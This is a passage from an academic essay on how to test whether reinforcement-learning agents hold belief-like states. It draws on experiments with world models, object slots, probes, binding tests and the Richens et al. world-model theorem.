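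The rats that remembered the salt are a problem for the simplest form of the view. While the rats were thirsty and had enough salt, water and salt solution served their goal equally well, so on this view they should have grouped the two together. Evidently they kept the difference. Amir and colleagues could reply that a rat always has an interest in salt, since their account includes lasting dispositions as well as momentary goals. That reply is reasonable, but it weakens their challenge to decoupling, because an agent with broad enough lasting interests will represent most of the distinctions that any particular goal might need.

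Their own framework also keeps some information separate from the current goal. In the 2025 paper, they assume for simplicity that the agent has a fixed model of its environment, which predicts what it will observe after each action. The agent's goal then determines how possible experiences are grouped into states. When a rat goes from hungry to thirsty, the grouping changes, but the rat can still use the same model to work out which paths lead to water. The model's predictions are better candidates for belief than telic states, which by definition include an evaluation.

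### How much separation to ask for

Full decoupling would be an unreasonable requirement if it meant that an agent's goals couldn't influence what it represents. A botanist and a jogger who visit the same wood form different beliefs about it because they are interested in different things. Although the botanist's interests influenced what she noticed about the ferns, she can still use that information if she later wants to draw them, sell them or keep her dog away from them. Starzak and Newen's condition allows this kind of influence because it requires only sufficient decoupling.

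A reasonable test applies only after the agent has stored the information. If its goal then changes but the facts don't, the information should remain accurate and the agent should be able to use it to pursue the new goal. An agent that never learned about the salt because nothing led it there simply lacks information. But if an agent knows about the second exit at R and can't use that knowledge at the fork, its information isn't fully separate from its motivation, because its earlier goal still limits how it can use what it knows.

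Decoupling comes in degrees. One way to measure it is to compare three scores on the new goal: the agent's score before it learns of the change, its score after it learns of the change but without further practice in the real environment, and its score after full retraining. If these are 0, 3 and 4, the stored information supplied three quarters of the improvement achieved by full retraining. The assessor should repeat this for several new goals, including some that the old goal gave the agent no reason to pursue, because an agent may do well when a familiar reward loses its value but badly when a place it used to ignore becomes the target.

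An agent could also score well by relearning very fast, so the measure needs a control. Researchers can rule out relearning in the world model by holding its weights fixed while the reward changes. They can also alter the model's predictions at the fork to test whether the new choice depends on them. Animal researchers can only approximate these controls, by withholding the food during the test and damaging parts of the brain.

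## Testing whether the agent represents objects and their properties

Starzak and Newen's second condition requires an agent's information to have reusable parts, as the parrot Alex's did, so that the agent can match one object with different properties and one property with different objects. Information can be separate from an agent's goals without meeting this condition. For example, a device could have one lamp for each situation it can be in. Changing its goal wouldn't alter the lamps, but their signals would share no parts.

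Suppose one room contains a red key and a blue ball, and another contains a blue key and a red ball. An agent that meets the condition can tell the rooms apart, although both contain something red, something blue, a key and a ball. It also uses the same internal feature for red in both rooms. An agent with an unrelated code for each of the four kinds of object could tell the rooms apart, but its codes for the red key and the red ball would have nothing in common. An agent with features for red, blue, key and ball, but no record of which colour goes with which shape, could reuse those features across rooms but would confuse these two.

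Matching properties to objects is called "binding". *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) tests it by swapping properties between two objects and checking whether a model ranks the true objects above the swapped ones. CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures with text, fails to bind properties in combinations it hasn't seen. Similar models trained from scratch on artificial scenes did so almost perfectly for unseen objects, once their training covered enough of the possible combinations. Recognising individual colours and shapes took much less coverage, so an agent's success at that doesn't show that it can bind them. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) finds that CLIP's binding gets worse as the number of colours and shapes grows.

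Designers may build this kind of structure into an agent, for example by dividing its latent state into one part per object. The structure may also emerge during training inside an undivided vector, such as Dreamer's latent state, where an assessor has to search for it.

### Agents with a slot for each object

Mosbach, Ewertz and colleagues (2024), in *SOLD*, describe an agent that trains in imagination, as Dreamer does, but divides its latent state into several vectors called slots. An encoder turns each image into a grid of features, and the slots compete for places in the grid:

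$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{q(Z_{t-1})\,k(F_t)^\top}{\sqrt{D}}\right)$$

Here $Z_{t-1}$ contains the slots from the previous frame, $F_t$ contains the features of the new image, and $q$ and $k$ are learned functions that convert both to vectors of length $D$. Each entry of $A$ is the weight one slot gives to one place in the image. The softmax makes the weights at each place add up to 1 across the slots, so if one slot gives more weight to the ball, the others give it less. The model then updates each slot using the average of the image features, weighted by that slot's entries in $A$. Because each slot starts from its previous value, the slot that represented the ball in one frame tends to represent it in the next. A decoder turns each slot into a picture and a mask, and the model is trained to make the combined picture match the image, which doesn't require labeled objects.

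The world model then predicts the next set of slots from all the earlier slots and actions:

$$\hat{Z}_{t+1} = p_\psi(Z_{0:t}, a_{0:t})$$

where $\psi$ stands for the model's weights. One part of the network relates each slot to its own past, and another relates the slots to one another at a single moment. The model can therefore learn both how a block moves and how it responds to the robot's gripper.

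Mosbach and colleagues tested SOLD with a simulated robot arm on eight tasks. In four, the arm had to reach, push or lift a red object, or reach the reddest one. In the other four, the target was the odd one out, such as the only object of a different colour, so the agent couldn't rely on any fixed colour.

| Average success rate | SOLD | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | SOLD with an ordinary encoder instead of slots |
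|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red target | 89.4% | 81.7% | 84.2% | 55.1% |
| Odd one out | 74.6% | 33.1% | 17.3% | 6.9% |

The odd-one-out tasks are more relevant to belief because the agent has to compare the colours of different objects. SOLD's large advantage on these tasks suggests that its slots help it compare colours across objects. DreamerV3 still reached 70.0% when it had to push the odd block, compared with SOLD's 80.6%, so an agent without slots can sometimes make such comparisons.

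But slots only separate objects from one another. Each slot is a single vector, which could represent "red cube" without representing colour and shape separately. SOLD's scores don't show whether its slots represent the two properties separately.

*Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Jelley and colleagues, 2025) describes OC-STORM, an agent whose division of the world into objects comes partly from people. People marked the important objects in six frames of each Atari game, and a pretrained network then tracked them. The world model received a vector for each object along with the ordinary image. After 100,000 frames of play, OC-STORM's mean score was 134.8% of the human level, against 114.2% for STORM, the same kind of agent without object vectors. The median was only slightly higher, at 43.8% against 42.5%. Most of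 the gain came from games where the tracking network could find every object that mattered. In Hollow Knight, a game with much busier graphics, OC-STORM beat one boss in 48% of fights, compared with 5% for STORM, but STORM did better against another boss.

OC-STORM could still meet Starzak and Newen's condition even though a pretrained network helps it find objects, because the condition concerns what an agent's states are like, not how it acquired them. Animals may also inherit some of their ability to pick out objects. But the pretrained network only supplies the world model's input, so to credit the agent with the structure, an assessor would have to show that the world model keeps the objects apart in its own predictions.

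*Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues, 2026) presents COMET, which combines slots with a tree search like MuZero's. Early in training, its average score across eight tasks was higher than those of the methods it was compared with. It learned faster and reached higher final scores on tasks that required comparing objects or their properties, but did only moderately well at lifting a block and pushing a cube. Vakhitov and colleagues think this is because its encoder sometimes put the cube and the background in the same slot. A slot may therefore not represent a single object, so researchers have to check what each one contains.

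In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) found that agents planned better when their slots separated objects more cleanly. In a task where an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target, the correlation between this separation and success was 0.96. When the researchers changed the colours after training, the agent with slots coped best. An agent that used similar pretrained image features without slots did nearly as well, so the pretrained features were probably the main reason the agent with slots coped. Every agent failed when objects had new shapes. This doesn't show that the agents couldn't represent shape, because a new shape also changes how a block moves when pushed.

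Neither change tests the condition directly, since the agents met new colours and shapes instead of new combinations of familiar ones. Nazirjonov and colleagues note that researchers had tested earlier object-centric world models for control only in conditions similar to those in training, and *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) describes their performance on unseen combinations of objects as "relatively understudied". There is more evidence about networks that answer questions about pictures. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) finds that networks with slots do better on the harder unseen combinations, and that ordinary networks catch up or overtake them only with enough varied data. If the same is true of agents, slots make this structure easier to learn but aren't necessary for learning it.

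### Finding structure in an undivided latent state

When an agent has no slots, researchers usually begin with a probe. They train it on the agent's activity in many situations, each labelled with the fact in question, and then test it on new ones. For a quantity such as an object's position, the usual score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the true position in situation $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the probe's prediction, and $\bar{y}$ is the average position. A perfect probe scores 1. One that always guessed the average would score 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

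A high score could reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the agent represents. Researchers therefore also give the probe a control task, in which it has to learn the same labels in shuffled order, and they train other probes on the raw input and on an untrained network. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, used all three controls on two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND. These are the best scores for two features of the Atari game Breakout:

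| Source of the probe's input | Ball, horizontal position | Paddle position |
|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | 1.00 |
| Untrained model | −1.21 | −1.14 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.53 |

The result for the ball shows that the models had made its position easier to read, because the same simple probe couldn't recover that position from the pixels. The perfect score for the paddle shows much less, since the probe did just as well from the pixels alone.

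Each of these probes detects one feature, so they can't show whether the agent represents that feature the same way in different objects. An assessor could test this by training a probe for red on scenes with keys and using it on scenes with balls. If it works, the agent's representations of red keys and red balls have something in common. If it fails, but a new probe trained on balls succeeds, the agent probably encodes red separately for keys and balls.

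An agent might carry information without using it, so the last step is to alter the feature and see whether behaviour changes as predicted. Zhang shifted IRIS's internal activity along the probe's direction and found that larger shifts changed the model's predictions more, with correlations of at least 0.96. But Zhang measured only how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved to the right place. A large enough shift in almost any direction might change the predictions.

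### A planner without a world model

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, carried out all three steps on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. One careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so looking ahead helps. They trained probes on the agent's activity to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. Probes trained on the raw board instead did far worse.

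Together, the probes' predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The predictions became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, which suggests that the agent used the extra time to improve its plan.

The intervention used levels with a short route and a long one. Without the intervention, the agent takes the short route. The intervention added the probe's vector for "never" to the agent's activity at squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. If the agent plans with these features, it should take the long route and still solve the level. A comparison test used random vectors of similar size.

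| Layer of the network | Agent takes the long route: probe's vectors | Random vectors | Agent pushes a box the long way: probe's vectors | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is much stronger evidence than Zhang's, because Bush and colleagues predicted a particular change in behaviour and random vectors produced it far less often. It also shows some of the structure that Starzak and Newen require, because the agent's representations of different squares use the same vector for "a box will leave to the left".

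However, the experiment gives only limited evidence about how the agent represents objects. The designers gave the network's activity the same grid layout as the board, so the agent didn't have to learn to tell locations apart. The features also describe squares, and nothing in the experiment shows that the agent represents a box as the same box after it moves. The features are closer to intentions than to beliefs because they concern what the agent is going to do, though the direction of a push includes a prediction about the box.

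The agent is also model-free, meaning that its designers gave it no separate part for predicting states or rewards. Yet it forms plans, seems to evaluate them by their consequences, and acts on them. "Model-based" therefore describes what designers build into an agent, and a network can learn to predict the results of its actions without a built-in model. Dung's suggestion is about model-based agents, but if internal states are what qualify an agent for belief, there is no good reason to exclude this one before testing it. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a second game, but they leave open how commonly model-free agents learn to plan.

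An explicit world model doesn't guarantee good predictions. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 on simple tasks such as swinging up a pole. Both could earn high rewards from images even when their predicted latent states were already inaccurate a few steps ahead. They then removed TD-MPC2's reward, value and policy networks and planned with its predictions alone. On two of the three tasks, the versions trained on images did much worse. Those agents are model-based by design, but they seem to rely on these other networks to make up for a poor model.

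### When a probe and an agent disagree

A probe can find a feature in the present state even when the world model mispredicts how actions will change that feature. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested three versions of a world model on a simulated running robot. Probes could read the current speed of the robot's body with an $R^2$ of about 0.6. But the model's predictions of the effects of different actions five steps later scored between −6.33 and −3.36, worse than predicting no effect at all. Five versions of another model made less serious errors, so not all world models fail this badly.

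Probe scores may also be poor predictors of how well an agent performs. In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026), four models had probe scores within 0.03 of one another on each measure, but their success rates at pushing a block ranged from 49.3% to 92.7%. The information was about equally easy to read in all four models, so the difference in success came from something else.

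A failed intervention is also hard to interpret. If an edit along a probe's direction does nothing, the edit may be at fault. In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited the internal activity of three world models, including DreamerV3, to correct their predictions. Ten editing methods, some of them based on probes, had mostly small and inconsistent effects. Replacing the activity with what the same model computed from the real observation improved later predictions in all nine combinations of model and task, and beat the best of the ten methods in eight of them. A better test might be to copy activity from a scene with a blue key into an otherwise identical scene with a red one, then see whether the agent treats the key as blue.

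Accurate prediction isn't conclusive evidence that an agent represents objects and their properties either. Vakalis cites a 2024 finding by Vafa and colleagues that a model can do well on tests of its next prediction while its implicit account of how one state leads to another is incoherent. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues propose a test called an inductive bias probe. They repeatedly fit a model to small artificial data sets that are consistent with some account of the world, and examine how the model extends what it has learned to new cases. For example, the probe can check whether a model trained on planetary orbits favours Newton's laws when it learns a related task.

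The same method could reveal whether an agent has a general feature for colour. Suppose brief training teaches it that red keys earn a reward and blue keys don't. If the agent represents colour separately, it should then predict more reward from a red ball than from a blue one. If it stores each kind of object as a whole, the training would give it no basis for predicting a difference between the balls, even if it accurately predicts what keys and balls do.

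### Objects that go out of sight

An agent has to keep track of an object to represent it as having different properties at different times. For example, it has to represent a key that is now in a closed box as the same key that was on the floor. Researchers have tested this ability, object permanence, mostly in networks trained on video. They show a network a possible event and an impossible one, such as an object vanishing behind a screen, and check whether the impossible event produces the larger prediction error. Psychologists use a similar method with infants, measuring how long they look at each event.

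*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) tested V-JEPA, a model that learns by predicting hidden parts of videos. V-JEPA scored 85.7%, 70.7% and 72.1% on object permanence in three sets of tests, well above untrained networks. It did worse on collisions, and on gravity and solidity in one of the sets. *IntPhys 2* (2025) uses more complex scenes and tests permanence along with three other principles. Most of the models tested scored about 50%, the same as guessing, while people were almost perfect. V-JEPA's success in simpler scenes may therefore depend heavily on how the scenes look.

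These networks don't take actions, so the tests can't show whether an agent would act on its information about a hidden object. SOLD provides a little evidence that an agent can. In one of its pushing tasks, the arm hid the marker for the goal, and the network that chooses actions still gave weight to the marker's slot from 15 steps earlier, when the marker was last visible. But these weights show where the network got its information, not how it used it. To test that, an assessor could hide a key, let the agent go to fetch it, and then repeat the run with the agent's memory replaced by one from a room that never had a key. If the agent no longer goes to the hiding place, its memory of the key was guiding it in the first run.

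### The missing blue ball

The most direct test of the condition is to leave one combination of colour and shape out of training. Suppose an agent learns in rooms that contain a red key, a blue key or a red ball, but never a blue ball. Shape determines what happens when the agent walks into an object. The agent picks up keys, but balls roll away. Colour determines where an object earns a reward, which is on the mat of the same colour, red or blue. The assessor then holds the agent's weights fixed, puts a blue ball in the room, and records what the agent predicts and does. If the agent represents colour and shape separately, it should predict that the ball will roll away and try to push it to the blue mat.

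| Response to the blue ball | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Expects it to roll and pushes it towards the blue mat | The agent represents colour and shape separately |
| Expects to pick it up and take it to the blue mat | It treats the ball as a blue key |
| Expects it to roll and pushes it towards the red mat | It treats the ball as a red ball |
| Expects to pick it up and take it to the red mat | It falls back on the commonest colour and shape |
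| Responds differently from run to run | It stores the three familiar kinds as wholes and has no code for a fourth |
| Succeeds with the ball alone but confuses the colours when a red key is also present | It represents the properties but binds them to the wrong objects |
| Starts correctly, but the ball turns red or into a key as the agent imagines further ahead | It can represent the new combination but can't predict with it |

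Some of these errors are reasonable. In training, everything blue was a key and every ball was red, so an agent that expects a blue thing to be a key has learned a pattern that held there. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that shape usually outweighs colour when reinforcement learning agents generalise, so an agent is more likely to treat the blue ball as a red ball than as a blue key. If it does, a probe for colour can show whether it failed to register the blue or registered it and ignored it. The assessor should also train other agents with a different object missing each time, because a test with only one missing object can't show whether a weakness is general or specific to one colour or shape.

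Three kinds of object are probably too few for a fair test. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) trained image generators on pictures of single objects with four possible shapes and eight possible colours. When training included a quarter of the 32 combinations, the generators got both shape and colour right in 38.4% of held-out cases. With three quarters of the combinations, they got all of them right. Accuracy levelled off at about six training combinations per shape. The blue-ball test also trains on three quarters of its combinations, but that is an average of only 1.5 per shape. If agents learn as these generators do, an agent could fail the test because it has seen too little variety, and pass after training with more colours. Results also varied between training runs with the same set of combinations, from 68.8% to 100% in one case, so the test needs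 more than one trained agent.

A success can also mislead. If the agent uses a pretrained vision network, the network's training images probably included blue balls, in which case the combination isn't new. A decoded picture of a blue ball is weak evidence too, because a network could copy the ball's colour and outline from the image without representing it as a ball. How the agent expects the ball to behave and where it tries to take the ball are better evidence.

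Starzak and Newen ask for only a little structure, so an agent doesn't need a perfect score. It meets their second condition if, after varied training, it handles most held-out combinations correctly, and if altering its colour feature changes which mat it chooses for both keys and balls. An agent that does well only with combinations from its training has given no evidence of meeting the condition, even if its designer gave it slots.

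## Testing whether information recombines for new goals

An agent that represents colour and shape separately has reusable parts, but it may be able to use them only in tasks it has practised. Starzak and Newen also ask for recombination, which includes both using information for a goal the agent never trained on, such as reaching R in the maze, and joining pieces of information it learned separately.

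Suppose an agent trains on two tasks in the same house. In one, it starts at a locked door with a key in its hand and earns a reward for unlocking the door. In the other, it starts in the hall with empty hands and earns a reward for picking up the key, which lies in the kitchen. Researchers then hold its weights fixed, put it back in the hall with empty hands, and give it the new goal of getting behind the door. The agent has never made this trip but could plan it by working back from the goal. Getting through requires unlocking the door, unlocking the door requires the key, and the key is in the kitchen.

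The agent can make this connection only if it represents the key in the kitchen and the key in its hand as the same kind of thing. If it represents one as "the thing to collect" and the other only as part of the scene at the door, it has both pieces of information but cannot combine them. The test is much less demanding than Evans's generality constraint, because it requires the agent to combine two particular pieces of information, not to form every possible combination.

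### What an agent needs in order to reach many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that can reach enough different goals must have learned what its actions lead to, even if its designers gave it no world model. They assume an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. They also assume that the agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. The maze with food and water would qualify only if the agent could walk back to the fork.

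A goal in their sense is to reach a state, or to take an action in a state, either now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can be chained, as in "eventually hold the key, then eventually unlock the door, then eventually be behind it", and a goal can also offer a choice between chains. A goal's depth is the number of links in its longest chain, so the key example has a depth of 3.

The last assumption is competence. For every goal $\psi$ up to depth $n$, the agent's policy $\pi$ must satisfy

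$$P(\tau \models \psi \mid \pi, s_0) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} P(\tau \models \psi \mid \pi', s_0)$$

where $\tau$ is the agent's run from the starting state $s_0$, and $\tau \models \psi$ means that the run achieves the goal. The number $\delta$ is the permitted failure rate. If the best possible policy would achieve a goal 80% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.25, the agent must achieve it at least 60% of the time. The proof assumes nothing about how the agent learned or how it works inside, except that it always takes the same action in the same circumstances.

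The proof works by offering the agent a bet and seeing which side it takes. Suppose the door has a sticky lock that opens on 70% of tries and then locks itself again. The agent can turn left first and succeed if the lock then opens at most $k$ times in ten tries, or turn right first and succeed if it opens more than $k$ times. Its first turn shows which option it has chosen. When $k$ is 6, the lock has a 65% chance of opening more than six times, so a perfect agent turns right. When $k$ is 7, the lock has a 62% chance of opening at most seven times, so the agent turns left. An observer who knows nothing about the lock can raise $k$ one step at a time, see the agent switch at 7, and conclude that the lock opens on roughly 70% of tries.

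A less competent agent may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less exact. Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most

$$\left|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\big(1-P_{ss'}(a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $P_{ss'}(a)$ is the true probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ is the observer's estimate. Ten tries at the lock make a goal of depth 21, because each try has two links (returning to the lock and seeing the result) and the first turn adds one more. For a perfect agent, the bound is then about 0.145. For an agent that does only half as well as the best policy, the bound falls to 0.01 at a depth of about 8,400. An agent can therefore fail often and still have to encode accurate information, as long as its competence extends to very long goals. The bound is less informative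 about rare events. If the lock opened once in a thousand tries, the permitted error at depth 21 would be 0.01, ten times the probability itself.

Richens and colleagues turn the proof into an algorithm that needs only the agent's policy, not its weights or internal activity. It goes through every combination of state, action and outcome, offers the agent the corresponding series of bets, and records where the agent switches. They tested a simpler version, with weaker guarantees, in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. The agents were trained on 500 to 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities.

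| Greatest goal depth setting | After 500 steps | After 5,000 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.082 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.044 | 0.031 |

Longer goals hardly helped with the agents that had taken only 500 steps, presumably because those agents had little accurate information to recover. The algorithm still recovered fairly accurate probabilities even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the competence that the theorem assumes. But these agents were model-based, meaning they learned an explicit model and planned with it. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover such a model from an agent's choices, but not that an agent built without a model has one, which would be more surprising.

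A second theorem shows why the goals must be long. An agent whose goals only concern the next step needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. If all its actions opened the lock equally often, any choice would be optimal whether the lock opened on 1% of tries or 99%, so an observer could learn nothing about that probability from the agent's choices. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to agents that see only part of their environment.

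### Information in a policy and information an agent can reuse

The theorem is about what someone can work out from an agent's choices. Richens and colleagues say it does not prove that the agent uses a model, for example to plan, or prove anything deeper about what the agent knows.

An agent that acts from a lookup table shows the gap. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome. With a hundred bets for each combination, a designer could store the right first move for all 200,000 bets in a table, along with directions for getting from any state to any other. The algorithm would recover accurate probabilities from this agent. Yet none of the agent's internal states would carry the information that the lock opens on 70% of tries. That information would be spread over a hundred rows, which agree only because the designer filled them in consistently.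 If the lock became stiffer, someone would have to correct the rows one by one. And if the agent received a goal that wasn't in the table, such as keeping the door shut for ten steps, the rows about the lock wouldn't help it.

An agent that reuses one state across goals would respond to interference differently from one that stores a separate answer for each goal. Suppose an assessor finds a feature of the agent's activity that seems to represent the lock's reliability, and changes it to represent 30%. If the agent then chooses as though the lock were unreliable across many different goals, it is using one state for all of them. If only one choice changes, the agent probably stores its answers separately.

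Richens and colleagues warn that using interventions of this kind as evidence for a world model can be circular, because expecting an agent to adapt consistently to them is nearly the same as assuming that it has a world model. This objection matters less when testing whether one state serves many goals, because the assessor doesn't have to assume that the agent will respond consistently and can find that it doesn't.

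The theorem also differs from an account of belief because it measures competence in the real environment and so recovers the real probabilities, whereas an agent's beliefs can be false. Richens and colleagues show that the same algorithm can also recover an agent's mistakes if we assume instead that the agent acts nearly perfectly according to its own model. That version would be more useful for finding beliefs, but it assumes that the agent has a model.

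### Information that an agent learns but doesn't use

Tolman and Honzik's rats learned a maze before they were rewarded for it. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent learning* that artificial networks mostly fail at this. On their view, a network learns to use the information its current task needs, and often can't use other information later, even when it has clearly stored it.

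Their simplest test uses codebooks, each of which replaces 40 symbols with others from a set of 128. The researchers trained a transformer on the full definitions of 4,096 codebooks and on exercises in encoding messages with them. For some codebooks, they left certain symbols out of all the exercises but kept them in the definitions. Afterwards the network could recite those definitions, and it could encode the missing symbols when the definition was in its input. Without the definition in its input, it scored close to zero on messages made up of those symbols. It had learned what each symbol stood for and how to encode, but it couldn't combine the two. The same thing happened when the network learned a relation in one direction, such as "X contains Y", and then had to state it in reverse.

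Another test more closely resembles the example of the key and the door. Lampinen and colleagues trained reinforcement learning agents on pixel input in 3,072 mazes, each with 20 objects. In every maze, 15 objects served as goals during training. The agents often passed the other five, but never had to go to them until the test. They did much worse on this test than when they had to reach a familiar goal from a new starting point, and some of their successes may have come from wandering until they found the object.

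These agents learned by a model-free method, so their failure isn't direct evidence against Dreamer or MuZero. But their training also required them to reconstruct everything they saw, much as DreamerV3's does. Reconstruction evidently wasn't enough to make the location of an unused object available for a new goal.

The researchers then chose an earlier episode that contained the relevant information and added it to what the network was processing, along with some irrelevant episodes in most of the tests. This nearly solved the codebook and reversal tests. It also helped significantly in the mazes, but the agents still did far worse on the unused objects than on the familiar ones. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that planning a long route to a new goal from a memory is harder than looking up a single fact.

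Retrieval also worked only after suitable training. Networks trained without examples of using information within a single episode or document reached about 12% on the reversals and 6% on the codebooks, even when given the relevant record. An agent trained in 100 mazes instead of 3,072 also didn't generalise well to the unused objects. Irrelevant records didn't really help on the reversals, so the improvement there came from the content of the records.

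Stored experience is a weak candidate for belief in DreamerV3 and MuZero because neither agent consults it when acting. It is a better candidate in an agent that does. In these experiments, however, the researchers chose which episode the agent consulted, and finding the right episode is a large part of remembering. An assessor should credit an agent only with information it can find on its own. An occasional failure to find it shouldn't rule out belief, since people also sometimes fail to recall what they believe.

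*Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) reports the more positive result that language models perform better after exploring without reward. This general improvement is compatible with Lampinen and colleagues' finding that a network couldn't later use particular facts it had taken in.

### Joining pieces of behaviour

Researchers call it "stitching" when an agent reaches a goal by joining parts of separate runs. An agent can stitch without storing any facts. If a Q-learning agent makes one trip from L to the food and then another from S that stops at L, it can afterwards go all the way from S to the food, a trip it has never made. It can do this because it used the value it learned for L on the first trip to update its estimates on the second. But those values are only for reaching the food, so they don't help the agent if the food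 spoils. Stitching is therefore evidence of recombined information only when the agent can do it for goals it didn't train on.

*Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki et al., 2025) tested model-free agents that receive a goal as part of their input. The agents carried boxes around a grid divided into quarters. In training, they only moved boxes from one quarter to a neighbouring one. In the test, they had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter, which they could do with two familiar moves in a row. DQN succeeded almost every time with one box, but its success rate fell as the number of boxes rose, reaching 0% with four.

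Many of these failures came from arrangements of boxes that the agent had never seen. If it left one box in the middle quarter and carried another on towards the goal, the boxes were spread out in a way that never occurred in training. In another version, some boxes already stood on their targets during training and none did in the test. Every arrangement in that test could have appeared in training, and most methods did nearly as well as they had in training, even some that lack Q-learning's way of passing values between runs. Using larger networks narrowed the remaining gap more than changing the learning method did. An agent that fails to join two skills may therefore lack experience of the situations in between, or its network may be too small.

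Choosing an intermediate goal first seems to help. In *MSPR* (2026), simulated robots learned from short fragments of movement, none of which reached the test goals. HIQL, which picks an intermediate goal and then heads for it, averaged 87 when given the true state and 57 when given images. The best method without intermediate goals averaged 61 with the true state and 49 with images.

An agent may struggle to combine skills it has learned even when it is told the subgoals. *World Action Planner* (2026) tested π0.5, a model that controls a robot from images and instructions, on household tasks that combined two parts it had practised separately. A language model supplied the familiar instruction for each part at the right time. π0.5 still struggled to combine the parts, especially when the robot had to move towards a second target.

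### World models and unfamiliar combinations

*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) presents the most direct recent test of learned models. The researchers trained world models on recordings of experts doing one task, then had a planner use the models for a different task in the same environment. In one case, the recordings show experts pushing a T-shaped block to a target (Push-T), and the new task is only to move around without touching the block (Avoid-T). The researchers checked statistically that each kind of state and each action in the new tasks was familiar by itself, so mainly the combinations were new.

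| Success rate of planning | LeWM | SMWM | DINO-WM | DriftWorld | A predictor given the true state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (trained) | 84.7% | 84.7% | 74.0% | 43.3% | 92.7% |
| Avoid-T (new) | 27.3% | 85.3% | 11.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Stack-T (new) | 46.0% | 32.0% | 40.7% | 19.3% | 70.7% |
| Insert-Peg (trained) | 26.7% | 70.0% | 35.3% | 63.3% | 74.0% |
| Extract-Peg (new) | 6.0% | 24.0% | 11.3% | 18.7% | 16.7% |

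The last column tests prediction separately from perception, using a predictor that received the objects' positions directly instead of images. It had no trouble with Avoid-T, which suggests that the recordings contained enough information about free movement and that the image-based models failed partly because of how they represented the scene. It did badly on Extract-Peg, where the robot has to handle the peg. What it had learned about contact in one task didn't carry over well to another.

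Nam and colleagues also found signs of a shortcut. If experts nearly always act the same way in some situation, a world model can do well in training by predicting what usually happens next, instead of what the given action would do:

$$T^{\pi}(s' \mid s) = \sum_a T(s' \mid s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

Here $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the true probability of reaching $s'$ after action $a$, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is how often the experts take that action. The sum depends on the state but no longer on the action. In Push-T, experts who are far from the block move towards it, so a model could predict "closer to the block" whatever action it receives. When the researchers kept the state fixed and changed the action, LeWM's internal activity changed less in the regions where experts behaved most uniformly.

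This shortcut counts against belief more than an ordinary gap in knowledge does, because a model that relies on it has learned predictions that build in the experts' goal, so its information isn't fully decoupled from motivation either. SMWM, which was also trained to infer each action from the states before and after it, kept its full success rate on Avoid-T. That is a hint that training can discourage the shortcut, though SMWM did poorly on the new tasks that involved contact.

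Better training can also let an agent use transitions it has never experienced. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026) withheld goals and some of the transitions that lead to them during training, then scored agents from 0 to 1 on reaching those goals by short paths. Two ways of learning a policy averaged 0.38 and 0.23 with ordinary models that predict the next state, and 0.86 and 0.75 with the paper's compositional training. A perfect planner restricted to the transitions seen in training would have scored 0.26, so the high scores can't have come from replaying stored transitions. The advantage was smaller in AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms, where one of the policies scored 0.72 with compositional training and 0.40 without it.

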